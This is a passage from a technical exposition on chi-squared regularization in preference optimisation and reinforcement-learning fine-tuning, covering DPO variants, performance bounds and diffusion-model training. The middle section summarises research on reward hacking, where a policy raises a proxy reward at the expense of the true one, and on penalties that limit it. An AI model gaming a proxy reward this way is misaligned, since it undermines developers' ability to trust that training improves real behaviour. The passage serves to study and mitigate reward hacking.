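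*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Audrey Huang and co-authors, 2024) built on this by changing direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. The original method treats β ln w as the reward the model implicitly assigns to a response. The new version uses β(w + ln w), which corresponds to a penalty on both divergences. Raising a response to 100 times its old probability then requires an implicit reward about 104β higher than that of an unchanged response, compared with 4.6β in the original method.

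This method does have a performance guarantee. The reward it loses relative to any comparison policy is at most a quantity that grows with the square root of that policy's d_2 from the old model, so the guarantee is useful if some good policy is close to the data. It assumes that human preferences follow a standard statistical model and that the model being trained can represent the solution.

Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan applied the χ² divergence to reward hacking, where a policy raises a proxy reward at the expense of the true one. Suppose the two rewards have a positive correlation c under the old policy, and measure both in standard deviations from their old averages. We can write the proxy as c times the true reward plus √(1 − c²) times a remainder with mean 0 and variance 1. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the remainder's mean under the new policy is at most √χ² in size, which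 gives

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − c²) χ²)) / c.

With c = 0.9 and a χ² divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.6 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.18, but at a χ² divergence of 4 it doesn't guarantee any true gain.

Their χ² divergence compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there, and it never exceeds the divergence between trajectory distributions. They reported that in four settings, including language-model training from human feedback, penalising it reduced reward hacking more than the usual KL penalty on actions did. For language models, though, it is little smaller than the trajectory divergence, because each state contains all the text so far and different responses never lead to the same state.

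More recently, Li, Zhao and Zhao (2026) studied image generation in *Elucidating the Design Space of Regression-Based Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. They showed that an existing method used the linear weights of a χ² penalty but left out the cutoff at zero. The implied weights were negative on 87% of training steps, and training later collapsed. Restoring the cutoff prevented the collapse and gave higher rewards than exponential weights. This supports using χ² weights in training, but higher rewards are not evidence of less over-optimisation.

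The inequality gives only a weak bound for long responses. Since d_2 is at least exp(KL), a KL divergence of 0.01 per token over 1,000 tokens makes √d_2 at least 148, and a reward model with a typical error of 0.1 could then be wrong by 15 on average. Q also has to remain the distribution on which developers checked the reward model. TETPO, P3O and VCPO limit the model's distance from a recent copy, and their experiments used no penalty for moving away from a fixed starting model, so many small updates can still take the model far from where it began.
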